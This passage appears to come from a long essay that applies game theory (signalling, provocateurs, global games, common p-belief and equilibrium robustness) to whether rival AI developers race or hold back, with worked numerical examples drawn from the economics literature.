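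Some rivals may want rank or power, as Drexler conceded, and not care about abundance at all. Suppose that 10 percent of developers are committed racers of this kind, whose costs stay below 0.1, while everyone else's cost doubles to at least 0.2. A 10 percent chance of a racing rival justifies racing only for a developer whose cost is below 0.18, so nobody else races, even though committed racers are twice as common as in the example where all costs doubled. A clear divide between rivals who value abundance and rivals who do not is less dangerous than a continuous range that includes many who value it a little.

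A rival that values shared abundance today may become a committed racer later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that a state's motives can change when its leaders do, or when overwhelming power comes within reach. Growth could also make it harder for a state to prove its motives by putting money at stake, because a sum that would be painful to lose now might be trivial in a much richer economy.

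### How talk can stop the spread

Telling each other that they mean to hold back may not reassure developers who race out of fear, because every type gains if its rival holds back and so seems to have reason to claim to be peaceful. This is the earlier problem with cheap talk, and an unenforceable arms control treaty shares it. Baliga and Sjöström show that when the multiplier condition holds, a simple code in which low-cost types call themselves hawks and high-cost types call themselves doves leads to an arms race with certainty.

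A code can work if the most and least aggressive types give the same message. Before choosing, each side says either "dove" or "hawk". The very tough types, who have the lowest costs and include all the committed racers, say "dove". The normal types, who have the highest costs, also say "dove". The fairly tough types in between say "hawk". The outcome then depends on which types have met.

| | Very tough rival ("dove") | Fairly tough rival ("hawk") | Normal rival ("dove") |
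|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough ("dove")** | Both race | Both race | Very tough side races alone |
| **Fairly tough ("hawk")** | Both race | Both restrain | Both race |
| **Normal ("dove")** | Very tough side races alone | Both race | Both restrain |

If both rivals say they are hawks, both hold back, because a committed racer would not say this. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both race. If both say "dove", they trust each other, sometimes mistakenly.

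Suppose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, d is 1.2 and slightly under 1 percent of developers are committed racers. Everyone races if the developers don't talk. If they do talk, the very tough types are those with costs below 0.15, the fairly tough have costs between 0.15 and 0.2, and the remaining 80 percent are normal. Both sides then hold back 64 percent of the time and both race 12 percent of the time. In the other 24 percent of cases, a very tough type races while a normal one holds back.

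No group gains by switching messages. A very tough type that says "dove" has an 80 percent chance of finding its rival unarmed, compared with 5 percent if it says "hawk". A normal type that said "hawk" would end up in a race 95 percent of the time. A fairly tough type cares most about matching its rival, and after it says "hawk", both sides always do the same thing. If it said "dove", it could either restrain and run a 15 percent risk of losing 1.2, or race and bear the burden of doing so against every rival.

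The word "dove" is believable because, under the code, it is only partly reassuring. A developer that hears it still thinks there is about a 16 percent chance that its rival is very tough, but that chance justifies racing only if the developer's own cost is below about 0.197. The fairly tough types, whose costs are just above those of the very tough, have already said "hawk". Everyone left who is not very tough has a cost above 0.2, so none of them has reason to race out of fear. The very tough types mislead their rivals by saying "dove", but they are too few to make the normal types ignore the word.

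As committed racers become rarer, the chance of an arms race in this equilibrium slowly approaches zero. In the example, the share of committed racers has to fall from just under 1 percent to less than 0.2 percent before both sides restrain themselves 81 percent of the time. If the share is above roughly 8 percent, no equilibrium of this form exists. Even when one exists, the players can always ignore all messages and race, and Baliga and Sjöström describe another informative equilibrium in which both sides restrain themselves only about half the time when committed racers are very rare. Talk does not help if the game is known to be a prisoner's dilemma, or if the main problem is a faulty warning system.

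Their historical examples include both honest and dishonest doves. In 1912 Britain sincerely approached Germany about limiting warships, and Germany responded with a hawkish stance. In 1935 Hitler agreed to a naval limit that he did not intend to respect. The 1963 test ban treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union may have been sincere on both sides. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" but later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These cases show that states have used each kind of message, but not that they chose their messages as the equilibrium requires, which is easier to test in a laboratory.

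Some AI developers who would accept joint restraint have to announce that they are hawks. If every developer signs the same peaceful statement instead, no one can learn from it who is likely to race.

### How a third party can bring the fear back

Talk can also make matters worse. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add a provocateur who knows the first side's cost and can only make a public statement. Everyone knows that the provocateur wants the first side to be aggressive. Their examples include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 and attacks in India by militants backed by Pakistan's intelligence agency. In an AI race, a politician or investor with inside knowledge of one developer could play this part.

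The provocateur sends a provocation only when it will change what the first side does. If the first side's cost of racing is very low, it will race anyway, and if the cost is very high, it will hold back anyway, so a provocation would only make the other side more hostile. Types with costs in between would hold back if left alone but will race if they expect the rival to. When the second side hears a provocation, it infers that the first is one of these types and is about to race. It therefore races too, unless its own cost is so high that it never would. The first side foresees this and races, as the provocateur intended.

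A provocateur also makes restraint less likely when no provocation comes, because the second side then learns that the first is not one of the types that can be provoked. Many of those types would have shown restraint without a provocateur, so ruling them out makes the second side more suspicious. In the earlier case, with costs from 0 to 1, μ at 0.1 and d at 0.9, both sides showed restraint 25 percent of the time. Adding a provocateur lowers that to about 5 percent, even though a provocation occurs only about 13 percent of the time.

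The two sides would find it hard to agree to ignore the statement, because neither can safely ignore it while expecting the other to react, and because it carries information about the first side. A private proposal to stay calm would prove little, because any type might make one. Leaders may also lose support at home if they appear weak after a provocation. Baliga and Sjöström leave open how far the two sides could defeat a provocation by exchanging messages of their own.

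A third party known to want restraint does not have the same power in this game. It would make the calming statement whatever it knew about the first side's cost, so the second side would learn nothing from it.

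## Global games, in which slightly noisy judgements of payoffs select one outcome

In the electronic mail game, doubt could only lead developers toward racing, because racing was the only choice that was ever dominant. If restraint might be dominant too, doubt can lead them toward either choice. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied what they called global games, in which chance picks the payoffs from a class of possible games and each player observes them with a small private error. They proved that, for two players with two choices each, eliminating dominated choices leaves only the risk-dominant one as the errors shrink toward zero.

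### Two estimates of the same prize

Suppose two AI developers know that T and L are both 6, but neither knows V, the value of joint restraint. At first, they consider all values of V across a wide range equally likely. Each then makes a private estimate that may be off by up to 1 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. If a developer's estimate is 10, V is between 9 and 11, and the rival's estimate is between 8 and 12. The rival's estimate is as likely to be above 10 as below it.

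Some estimates of V settle a developer's choice whatever its rival does. If V is below 6, it is less than T, so racing is dominant. At the high end, suppose that a V above 30 comes with so much danger that a developer does better to hold back even if its rival races.

Consider a developer that takes its own estimate of 6.5 at face value. To hold back, it needs to be 6/6.5, or 92 percent, sure that the rival will too. But there is a 28 percent chance that the rival's estimate is below 6, in which case the rival certainly races. The developer can therefore be at most 72 percent sure of the rival's restraint, so it races. The same reasoning leads a developer to race at any estimate up to about 6.95. Once both sides have worked that out, a developer with an estimate of 7.5 has to allow for the chance that the rival's estimate is below 6.95, and that chance is high enough that it races as well.

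Similar reasoning starts from high estimates and works down. A developer with an estimate of 29.5 needs to be only 20 percent confident that its rival will hold back in order to hold back itself. There is a 28 percent chance that the rival's estimate is above 30, where the rival is certain to hold back, so the developer holds back whatever it expects a rival with a lower estimate to do.

| Steps of reasoning | Certain to race below | Certain to restrain above |
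|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 29.3 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 23.5 |
| 20 | 11.3 | 18.8 |
| Without limit | 12 | 12 |

A developer with an estimate of 10 has to race by the ninth step, and one with an estimate of 20 has to restrain by the eighteenth. The two boundaries meet at 12.

There is a shortcut to that number. A developer whose estimate sits exactly on the cutoff expects restraint if the rival's estimate is higher and racing if it is lower, so it thinks the rival equally likely to do either. At those odds restraint is the better choice exactly when it is risk-dominant, so the cutoff is V = T + L, or 12 here. (A more careful developer would notice that it collects V only if the rival holds back, and that the rival is likelier to do so when V is high. This lowers the cutoff to about 11.7, and the adjustment disappears as the errors shrink.)

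So at V = 10 the developers race, though both would gain from joint restraint, and at V = 20 they both show restraint. Restraint is the only outcome above the dividing line in the global game. The electronic mail game had nearly the same line, but it was still an equilibrium above it for both developers to always race.

More accurate estimates do not restore cooperation at V = 10. They make each step of the reasoning shorter, so it takes more steps to reach the same conclusion. With errors of up to 1 and an estimate of 10, a developer is sure that V is above 6 and sure that its rival is sure of it, but the certainty stops at that second level. The developer still races if errors cannot exceed 0.01, even though the same certainty then extends through 200 levels.

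Few people would work through 18 steps of this reasoning, let alone thousands. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that they don't need to, because a player reaches the same answer by treating the rival's choice as a coin toss and choosing the best reply. They call such beliefs Laplacian, after Laplace's suggestion that we give unknown events equal probabilities. Experiments would have to show whether people do this in practice. Morris and Shin also mention that van Damme linked this "grain of doubt" to Schelling's work on surprise attack. In a global game, private estimates of the payoffs are enough to make fear build up.

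With many players, the equivalent of the coin toss is to treat every share of cooperating players, from none to all, as equally likely. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, apply this to a project that succeeds only if enough players join. Suppose that joining a pause in AI development costs each developer 30 percent of what a successful pause would be worth to it, and that the pause succeeds if at least 80 percent join. Under these "Laplacian" beliefs, the chance of success is 20 percent, too low to justify the cost, so nobody joins. If 60 percent were enough, the chance would be 40 percent and all would join. This example leaves out any gain from racing while the others pause, which would make joining less attractive.

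### When nobody would hold back alone

The right-hand column of the table depends on the assumption that a high enough V makes restraint worthwhile even against a racing rival. The original payoffs do not imply this, because a developer that holds back alone loses L however large V is.

Van Damme and Carlsson's own example, as Morris and Shin present it, does not have this gap. Two players decide whether to invest. Each gets θ if both invest, a lone investor gets θ − 1, and a player who stays out gets 0. An investor's return includes θ whatever the other player does, so investing alone is better than staying out when θ is above 1. Reasoning inward from high and low values of θ then leads to a cutoff of one half.

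If V is the only unknown and no value of V justifies holding back alone, elimination can start only from low values of V. It still reaches 12, so developers race below that point in every equilibrium. Above 12, both developers hold back in one equilibrium. In another, both race at every estimate, because a developer that expects its rival to race gets 0 by racing and −6 by holding back, however large V is.

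Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, find the same pattern between two armed groups that decide in each period whether to attack. Each group has a private estimate of what peace is worth. Always attacking is an equilibrium however accurate the estimates are, because no estimate is high enough to make peace the best choice whatever the other group does. In the most peaceful equilibrium, each group keeps the peace when its estimate is above a threshold. As the errors in the estimates shrink to zero, lasting peace survives only if it is risk-dominant. In such games, risk dominance limits when cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it.

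Values at the upper end need not be likely. Morris and Shin stress that the mere possibility of dominant choices influences behavior, however small the errors. But the values in between must also be possible. According to Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, van Damme and Carlsson require an unbroken path from each state to one where a choice is dominant, and that choice must stay risk-dominant along the whole path. If V could be below 21 or above 30 but never in between, a developer with an estimate of 20 would know that its rival's estimate was nowhere near 30, so reasoning that starts from the top would never extend to that developer.

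An AI developer might hold back even when its rival is racing if the danger added by its own racing would harm it more than falling behind would. Abundance might also lead it to hold back. In Drexler's example of thousandfold growth, even a party left with a tenth of the total is far richer than it was. If two parties that both grab for more end up with only what they started with, giving way to a grab is far better than joining in, so L is negative. If a lone grab also fails more than 8 percent of the time, V exceeds T and restraint is dominant.

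That argument depends on the winner leaving the loser its tenth. Drexler's later figures put the loser's payoff at −100, which is worse than the average result of a mutual bid for domination, so no amount of shared wealth makes it worthwhile for one side to hold back when its rival does not.

### Whether more for everyone is enough

The overall scale of the payoffs does not affect the condition V > T + L. If V, T and L all double, both sides double, and the confidence threshold L/(V − T + L) stays the same. The table shows several ways a richer world might change the stakes. Where it lists restraint as the outcome, restraint is guaranteed only if reasoning can also start from the top.

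| Change in the stakes | V | T | L | Confidence threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | Race |
| Everything grows a thousandfold | 10,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0.60 | Race |
| Only V doubles | 20 | 6 | 6 | 0.30 | Restrain |
| V doubles, T and L grow by half | 20 | 9 | 9 | 0.45 | Restrain |
| V doubles, T is unchanged, L triples | 20 | 6 | 18 | 0.56 | Race |

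Abundance helps if the value of sharing grows faster than the sum of what a lone racer wins and what a lone restrainer loses. From the starting point, it has to outgrow that sum by more than a fifth. In the last row, each developer has twice as much to gain from joint restraint and nothing extra to gain by racing alone, but a lone restrainer loses so much more that both race.

If a lone bid for domination fails one time in ten, Drexler's figures give a V of 95, a T of 80 and an L of 100. V is far below the 180 it would need, and multiplying all three values by a thousand doesn't change that result. If V and T stay the same, L has to drop below 15, so the losing side must end up almost as well off as it would after a mutual bid.

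In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, T and L both equal the advantage from racing, (0.5 − x)(A − B), and V is the shared danger c. Suppose AI becomes more valuable. If the prizes for first and second place rise by the same amount, the gap A − B stays the same, and so does the advantage from racing. If both prizes double, the advantage doubles too, and restraint becomes harder to sustain unless c also doubles, which it might because an accident would then destroy more.

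The claim that AI will produce enough for everyone does not by itself imply that rivals will cooperate. Drexler's argument needs the stronger claim that abundance makes sharing more valuable relative to winning (T) and losing (L). The point that people care less about a second hundred million dollars than about the first supports this claim for T. It supports it much less for L if the loser of an AI race could lose its independence or its existence.

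### Weapons, deterrence and unequal strength

Chassang and Padro i Miquel distinguish two motives for attacking. The predatory motive, T − V in the terms used here, is what a group gains by attacking a peaceful rival. The preemptive motive, L, is what it saves by attacking a rival that is itself attacking. When payoffs are common knowledge, only the predatory motive determines whether peace is possible. With private estimates, the preemptive motive also matters, even if the estimates are so accurate that a surprise attack on a peaceful rival almost never happens.

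Larger arsenals on both sides make war more destructive for the attacker, which weakens the predatory motive. They also make a surprise attack worse for the victim, which can strengthen the preemptive motive.

In their benchmark model, two groups fight over a prize. A group's chance of winning depends on its share of the weapons, and the damage it suffers depends on the enemy's weapons. Striking first makes the attacker's weapons more effective and the victim's less effective. As an example, suppose the prize is 20, a first strike doubles the effect of the attacker's weapons and halves that of the victim's, and damage equals the enemy's effective weapons up to a maximum of 40.

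| Weapons on each side | Surprise attacker gets | Each gets if both attack | Victim gets | Peace must be worth more than (known payoffs) | Peace must be worth more than (private estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 23 |
| 10 | 11 | 0 | −16 | 11 | 27 |
| 20 | 6 | −10 | −36 | 6 | 32 |
| 40 | −4 | −30 | −36 | −4 | 2 |
| 80 | −24 | −30 | −36 | −24 | −18 |

More weapons always make peace easier to sustain if payoffs are known. When payoffs are uncertain, a peace worth 25 can survive if each side has 2 weapons, fails at 10 and 20, and is possible again at 40. At first, extra weapons hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker. Once even a weakened retaliation is devastating, more weapons mainly deter. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this is why nuclear weapons may have helped keep the Cold War from becoming open war, while semi-automatic rifles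 have fuelled civil wars in Africa. The nearest equivalent in an AI race might be tools for sabotaging a rival's systems. A modest ability to sabotage could make both sides more nervous without deterring either.

Unequal strength can also help peace when judgements of payoffs are slightly noisy, although it always makes peace harder when payoffs are known. For rivals with different payoffs, peace is risk-dominant if the product of their values of V − T exceeds the product of their values of L. Suppose two equal groups each have V − T = 4 and L = 6. The products are 16 and 36, so they fight. Now one group becomes stronger. Its V − T falls to 2 because it is more tempted to attack, and its L falls to 2 because it has less to fear. The weaker group's V − T rises to 6, and its L falls to 4 because striking first would do it little good. The products are now 12 and 8, so peace is possible. Peace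 is lost if the stronger group's V − T falls to zero, so it depends on the weaker group keeping enough weapons to make an attack on it unattractive.

Outside intervention works in a similar way. When payoffs are known, an outsider's promise to step in after fighting begins makes war more likely, because the prospect of a long war deters attack. When each side has only a private estimate of the payoffs, the promise may help keep the peace by limiting how much a victim of surprise attack can lose. Similarly, if a developer were guaranteed not to fall permanently behind when it held back alone, L would be lower and the developer would need less confidence in its rival to hold back. The guarantee would have to avoid making racing more attractive.

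### Rivals who are less alike, and choices between more than two speeds

Very small errors imply that each side is almost certain of the other's payoffs. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, doubt that this is realistic, since a country's leader can hardly be that sure how much an enemy would lose from war. Their earlier model of arms races took the opposite extreme, in which the two sides' costs were independent. The later paper covers both extremes and the cases in between.

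Each player in the game has a hostility level, which rises as the cost of racing falls. Let F(s | t) be the probability that the rival's hostility is at most s when one's own is t. The game has a single equilibrium if raising s and t by the same small amount never raises F by more than 1/(d − μ) times that amount, where d is what a lone restrainer loses and μ is what a lone racer gains. Hostility levels that are independent and widely spread meet this condition because F rises slowly with s. Levels that are almost the same for both players can also meet it, because when s and t rise together, the rival's hostility is about as likely to be below s as before. The condition can fail when the levels have an intermediate amount of correlation.

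Whether rivals race can depend on how similar their costs are. In an earlier example, costs ran from 0 to 1, μ was 0.1 and d was 1. With independent costs, every developer raced, even two with costs of 0.8. If their costs are almost equal, a developer at the cutoff thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back, and the cutoff is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. Two developers with costs of 0.8 can then hold back, since each has reason to think the other's cost is about as high as its own. They can also both race, because when d is 1, no cost is high enough to make a developer hold back whatever its rival does.

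In the game of chicken, each player most wants the other to give way, but would rather give way than fight. Similar types help less in this game, because Baliga and Sjöström find that close correlation between the players' types makes several equilibria more likely. Drexler's thousandfold example becomes a game of chicken if a lone grab fails less than 8 percent of the time.

AI developers may also have more than two speeds to choose from, such as slow, moderate and fast. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2001), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extend the theory to any number of players and actions, provided that each player has more reason to choose a higher action when the others do. As the errors in players' judgements vanish, only one combination of strategies survives. Which one survives may depend on the exact distribution of the errors, unless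 the payoffs meet further conditions. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, shows that with more than two actions, more than one combination may survive when the players receive noisy signals of the whole payoff table. Knowing the payoffs may therefore not be enough to predict which speed developers will choose.

### A small change in beliefs can select either choice

The main objection to the theory applies to games with two choices as well as games with many. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz argue that van Damme and Carlsson's model selects the risk-dominant outcome because of the particular kind of doubt it introduces, and that other kinds, which look just as small, select other outcomes.

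One of their examples reverses the outcome of the electronic mail game, with payoffs that give the same 60 percent threshold as V = 10 with T and L at 6. Suppose that half of all messages go missing. A perilous state, in which restraint is dominant, replaces the scarce one. The computers still exchange messages only in the abundant state, where V is 10. If the second developer has received nothing, it thinks the perilous state is two thirds likely and shows restraint if the peril is serious enough. If the first developer has sent one message and had no reply, it thinks it two thirds likely that the message went missing, in which case the second developer shows restraint. That is more than the 60 percent it needs, so it shows restraint too. The same reasoning applies at every later message.

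After fifty messages in either version, both developers know that V is 10, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for dozens of levels. Yet only racing survives elimination in the original version, and only restraint does in the reversed one. The decisions differ between the versions because of a state of the world that both developers have long since ruled out.

Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this result is general. A choice is rationalizable if it remains after repeatedly eliminating choices that are not a best reply to anything the other players might still do. In an assurance game with known payoffs, both restraint and racing are rationalizable. For any rationalizable choice and any finite number of levels of belief, there is another set of beliefs that is almost identical through those levels and makes that choice the only rationalizable one. An observer who knew the stakes of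 an AI race, and what each developer believed through the first hundred levels, still couldn't be sure whether they would race. In the 2024 lecture notes *Global Games*, Yildiz shows that a public signal can have the same effect if it is precise enough compared with the private ones.

Economists still use global games despite this. In *Multiple equilibria?*, a guide for financial policymakers, Anand and König (2026) recommend them for separating crises with real causes from self-fulfilling ones. But they too warn that fragility depends on how information and beliefs are structured as well as on weak fundamentals.

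The objection assumes that each choice would be dominant under some payoffs, and that the players lack common knowledge that those payoffs are ruled out. Penta (2013) considers this too demanding in many settings, because it means giving up all common knowledge about payoffs. The assumption fails for restraint if no developer would ever hold back alone. Everyone racing is then an equilibrium whatever the developers believe, so no change in beliefs can make restraint the only choice. Beliefs can still make racing the only choice, even at V = 20, as in the original electronic mail game when the scarce state is 60 percent likely beforehand and 60 percent of messages go missing. The objection therefore counts against cooperation when no developer would hold back alone.

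Researchers also disagree about what makes a doubt small. Kajii and Morris, whose work Weinstein and Yildiz discuss, count a doubt as small only if the unusual state was unlikely from the start. The reversed game does not meet this condition, because before anyone sends a message there is an even chance that V is not 10. Under their definition, some nearby model of the example selects the risk-dominant choice, but none selects the other. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many real situations had no such starting point. The players simply have beliefs about each other, and the starting point is a device for describing those beliefs. AI rivals seem closer to this description, because they never all agreed on the odds before receiving their private information.

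An AI race also unfolds over time, and developers can learn from what their rivals do. In *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, Wang (2026) works out which strategies a small change in initial beliefs can single out in such games.

### Beliefs about one's own rank

Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, use rank beliefs to explain why the risk-dominant choice wins. A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponent's. For the two developers, this is the probability each gives to its own estimate of V being the higher one. If there is approximate common certainty of the players' rank beliefs, only one choice is rationalizable. In the example with two estimates, every developer's rank belief was one half, which is why the cutoff was V = T + L.

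Morris and Shin compare the problem to an exam in which you know your own score but nobody else's. A student who thinks their score is equally likely to have any rank in the class has the beliefs that the theory requires. It doesn't matter where those beliefs come from, so players can have them without receiving the "noisy signals" described in global games. This answers critics who had asked what those signals are supposed to be in real life.

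The cutoff moves if the rank beliefs are different. Suppose every developer, whatever its estimate, thinks there is a probability r that its own is the higher one. At the cutoff it then expects restraint from its rival with probability 1 − r. With T and L at 6, the threshold is 6/V, so the cutoff is

V = 6 / (1 − r).

At r = 0.5 this gives a cutoff of 12. The cutoff falls to 10 at r = 0.4, when each developer thinks the other probably values restraint more than it does, and rises to 15 at r = 0.6.

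Rank beliefs can also vary with the estimate. If values near 10 are typical, a developer with an estimate of 20 may suspect that it has overestimated and that its rival's estimate is lower. Its confidence in the rival is then below 50%. When this effect is strong enough, several outcomes can remain possible. The effect fades as private estimates become much more accurate than what everyone knew beforehand.

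Morris and colleagues leave Weinstein and Yildiz's result intact, because common certainty of rank beliefs is a condition on every level of belief, and an observer who knows only the first hundred levels can't confirm that it holds. But they replace a vague question about small doubts with one that makes sense to ask of AI developers, which is how each thinks its own interest in restraint compares with its rivals'. Two developers who each consider themselves 75 percent likely to value restraint more than the other will race at any V below 24. At V = 20, they would have shown restraint if each had put that chance at 50 percent.

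## Why shared confidence short of common knowledge can be enough

A developer at the cutoff of a global game is only half sure that its rival will cooperate, even when private estimates become more accurate. In *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, Monderer and Samet (1989) worked out how much shared confidence, or common p-belief, players need without common knowledge.

### What common p-belief requires

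An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, every player thinks it is at least p likely to have happened. A public event is the case where p equals 1. A fact is common p-belief when a p-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, every player thinks the fact is at least p likely. Monderer and Samet proved that this definition is equivalent to the endless chain that defines common knowledge, with "knows" replaced by "thinks at least p likely".

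Suppose a research institute publishes a report if the state is abundant and nothing if it is scarce. Each developer has a 90 percent chance of reading a published report, whether or not the other reads it. A developer that has read the report is certain of abundance and 90 percent sure that its rival has read it too. The event that both have read it is therefore 0.9-evident, and when it happens, abundance is common 0.9-belief, even if neither developer confirms to the other that it has read the report.

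At V = 10, with T and L at 6, each developer needs to be 60 percent confident that the other will restrain. If both plan to restrain only after reading a report, a developer that has read one is 90 percent confident that the other will restrain, so it does best to restrain too. A developer that has not read one races because, if abundance and scarcity were equally likely beforehand, it puts the chance that its rival has read one at about 8 percent. In the abundant state, both restrain 81 percent of the time, one restrains alone 18 percent of the time, and both race 1 percent of the time.

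The same reasoning works whenever abundance is common p-belief with p at or above the confidence threshold p*. Each developer can plan to restrain when it is at least p* sure that abundance is common p*-belief, and that is enough confidence if its rival has the same plan. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, a set of lecture slides on the article, shows that if racing is dominant in the scarce state and restraint is never dominant, both developers can restrain only when abundance is common p*-belief.

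Monderer and Samet's result covers any game with finitely many players and choices. An equilibrium is strict if each player would lose by departing from it alone. Both equilibria of the assurance game are strict. For each strict equilibrium, there is some p below 1 such that the players can still play it whenever the payoffs are common p-belief. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief with p near 1, there is an equilibrium in which the players very probably make the same choices as under common knowledge. Oyama notes that the players don't need to start from the same probabilities.

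### Why fifty confirmations are no better than one

*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) gives a procedure for finding how far common belief in a fact extends. For a given probability p, the procedure starts with every possible state and removes those in which some player assigns a probability below p either to the fact or to the true state being among those left. It repeats this until no more states are removed. Any states left form a p-evident event.

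In the message game with e = 0.1 and p = 0.6, the procedure removes the scarce state, then the case in which the first message was lost, then the case in which the reply was lost, and so on until nothing is left. At p = 0.4 it stops after removing the first two cases. Any event confined to the abundant state has a lowest message count, and a developer at that count has sent a message and received no reply. It thinks the message arrived and the reply was lost with probability (1 − e)/(2 − e), or 0.474. Abundance is therefore common 0.474-belief once the first message has arrived, and later messages never raise that figure.

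That explains the results in the message game. At V = 20 the developers need common 0.3-belief, which they have, so restraint can survive. At V = 10 they need common 0.6-belief, which no number of confirmations produces. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, compare this with a single message that nobody answers. Once it arrives, the good state is common (1 − e)-belief, which here means common 0.9-belief. The developers would do better with that one message, which leaves the same moderate doubt at every level, than with fifty confirmations that add dozens of levels of "I know that you know".

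Checking each belief about a belief separately can also be misleading. In *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, Morris (1999) distinguishes common p-belief from iterated p-belief. Under iterated p-belief, each player thinks the fact is at least p likely, thinks it at least p likely that the other player does, and so on, with each statement taken alone. Common p-belief is stricter because, at every level, each player must think it at least p likely that both players hold all the lower-level beliefs.

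One of Morris's examples has six equally likely states, and the fact is true in states 1, 2 and 3. The first player can distinguish only the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}, and the second only {1, 3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}. Suppose the true state is 3 and p is 0.6. The second player thinks states 1, 3 and 4 are equally likely, so it is two thirds sure of the fact, which is true in states 1 and 3. It is also two thirds sure that the first player knows about this confidence, which is true in states 3 and 4. But it is only one third sure that both are true, because that happens only in state 3. The players believe each separate statement in the chain with probability at least 0.6, yet the fact is not common 0.6-belief.

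Morris shows that a fact can almost always be iterated p-belief, with p as close to 1 as we like, yet never be common p-belief at any level above one half. A developer might therefore be fairly sure that its rival wants joint restraint, and fairly sure that the rival trusts it, but not sure enough that both are true.

### Which equilibria survive every small change in information

An outsider would find it hard to check what developers believe at every level. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, start instead from the probability that the payoffs are the expected ones, as judged before anyone receives private information. They call an equilibrium robust if, whenever that probability is close to 1, the players can still behave almost as the equilibrium prescribes, however information reaches them. This requires a shared prior, meaning the players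 agreed on the odds before learning anything.

In a two-player game with two choices and two matching equilibria, the risk-dominant one is robust and the other is not, leaving aside exact ties. Restraint is therefore robust if p* is below one half. Let δ be the prior probability that the payoffs are not those of the assurance game, perhaps because one developer is a committed racer. Morris and Shin give the formula for two players with the same threshold. However information reaches the developers, there is an equilibrium in which both restrain with probability at least

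1 − δ(1 − p*) / (1 − 2p*).

The table applies it with T and L at 6.

| V | Confidence threshold | Both restrain at least this often if δ is 5% | If δ is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or less | 0.50 or more | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 12.5 | 0.48 | 35% | 87% |
| 13 | 0.46 | 65% | 93% |
| 15 | 0.40 | 85% | 97% |
| 20 | 0.30 | 91% | 98% |
| 60 | 0.10 | 94% | 99% |

The case of V = 20 shows why one half is the dividing line. A developer then gives up on restraint only if it thinks its rival is more than 70 percent likely to race. Suppose that racing is certain in 5 percent of cases. Doubt can spread to further cases only if a developer that cannot tell them from the first 5 percent thinks the original cases are more than 70 percent likely. The further cases can then be at most 3/7 as probable as the original ones. Each later group of cases can be at most 3/7 as probable as the group before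 it, so the total, including the original 5 percent, cannot exceed 8.75 percent.

At V = 10, a developer races if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to race. Each further group of cases can then be up to 1.5 times as probable as the last, so a tiny initial doubt can spread to every case. When p* is one half, each group can be just as probable as the one before. In the message game, each later case is 1 − e times as probable as the one before, so doubt spreads without limit only if the threshold is close to one half or higher.

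If two rivals have different thresholds, the two must add up to less than 1, so a wary developer with a threshold of 0.6 can sustain restraint with a rival whose threshold is 0.3. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, extend the confidence threshold to games with many choices. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player does best by playing their part whenever they think the others are at least p likely to play theirs. Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust if the players' thresholds add up to less than 1. Suppose five developers have the same payoffs as before and a single racer would spoil restraint for the rest. Each threshold must then be below 0.2, which requires V to be above 30. With three or more players, some games have no robust equilibrium.

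The threshold is lower when racing is dangerous for everyone. Morris and Shin change the generals' payoffs so that when only one general attacks, both lose the same amount. The threshold is then below one half, however large the loss. If a developer racing alone caused an accident that hurt both developers equally, T would be −6 instead of 6. At V = 10 the threshold would drop from 0.6 to 0.27, and restraint would be robust.

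A binding plan would also work. If two generals have a reliable enough channel, they do well to agree, before any message goes out, that the first will attack whenever the enemy is unprepared and the second will attack after receiving one message. This plan fails in the message game only because the first general may prefer to stay in camp if no reply arrives. Generals who had to follow the plan wouldn't need common p-belief, and neither would developers that could commit themselves in advance.

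The guarantee in the table depends on a shared prior. Without one, the two developers may weigh the same cases differently, and each further group of cases can look large to whichever developer has to decide. As Weinstein and Yildiz would stress, AI rivals who never agreed on the odds cannot rely on this guarantee. Monderer and Samet's result still applies to them because it concerns only what each player believes now, but they would have to establish those beliefs directly.

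### When the choice is how fast to go

Common p-belief may not be enough for coordination when there is a continuous range of choices. Morris and Shin imagine the two generals in peacetime, trying to meet on a long street with an open-air bar at one end and a restaurant at the other. They want to meet at the bar if it is dry and at the restaurant if it is wet. The local general sees the weather, while the visitor has a forecast that is right 95 percent of the time, so the weather is common 0.95-belief whenever the forecast is right.

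If the visitor goes to the bar on a dry forecast and the restaurant on a wet one, the local general's best choice in dry weather is to stand 5 percent of the way from the bar to the restaurant, because there is a small chance that the visitor is at the restaurant. The visitor's best reply on a dry forecast is then to stand 9.5 percent of the way. Each adjustment shrinks the distance between their dry-weather and wet-weather spots by a tenth, so the only stable arrangement is to meet at the same place whatever the weather. A better forecast doesn't change this unless it is perfect.

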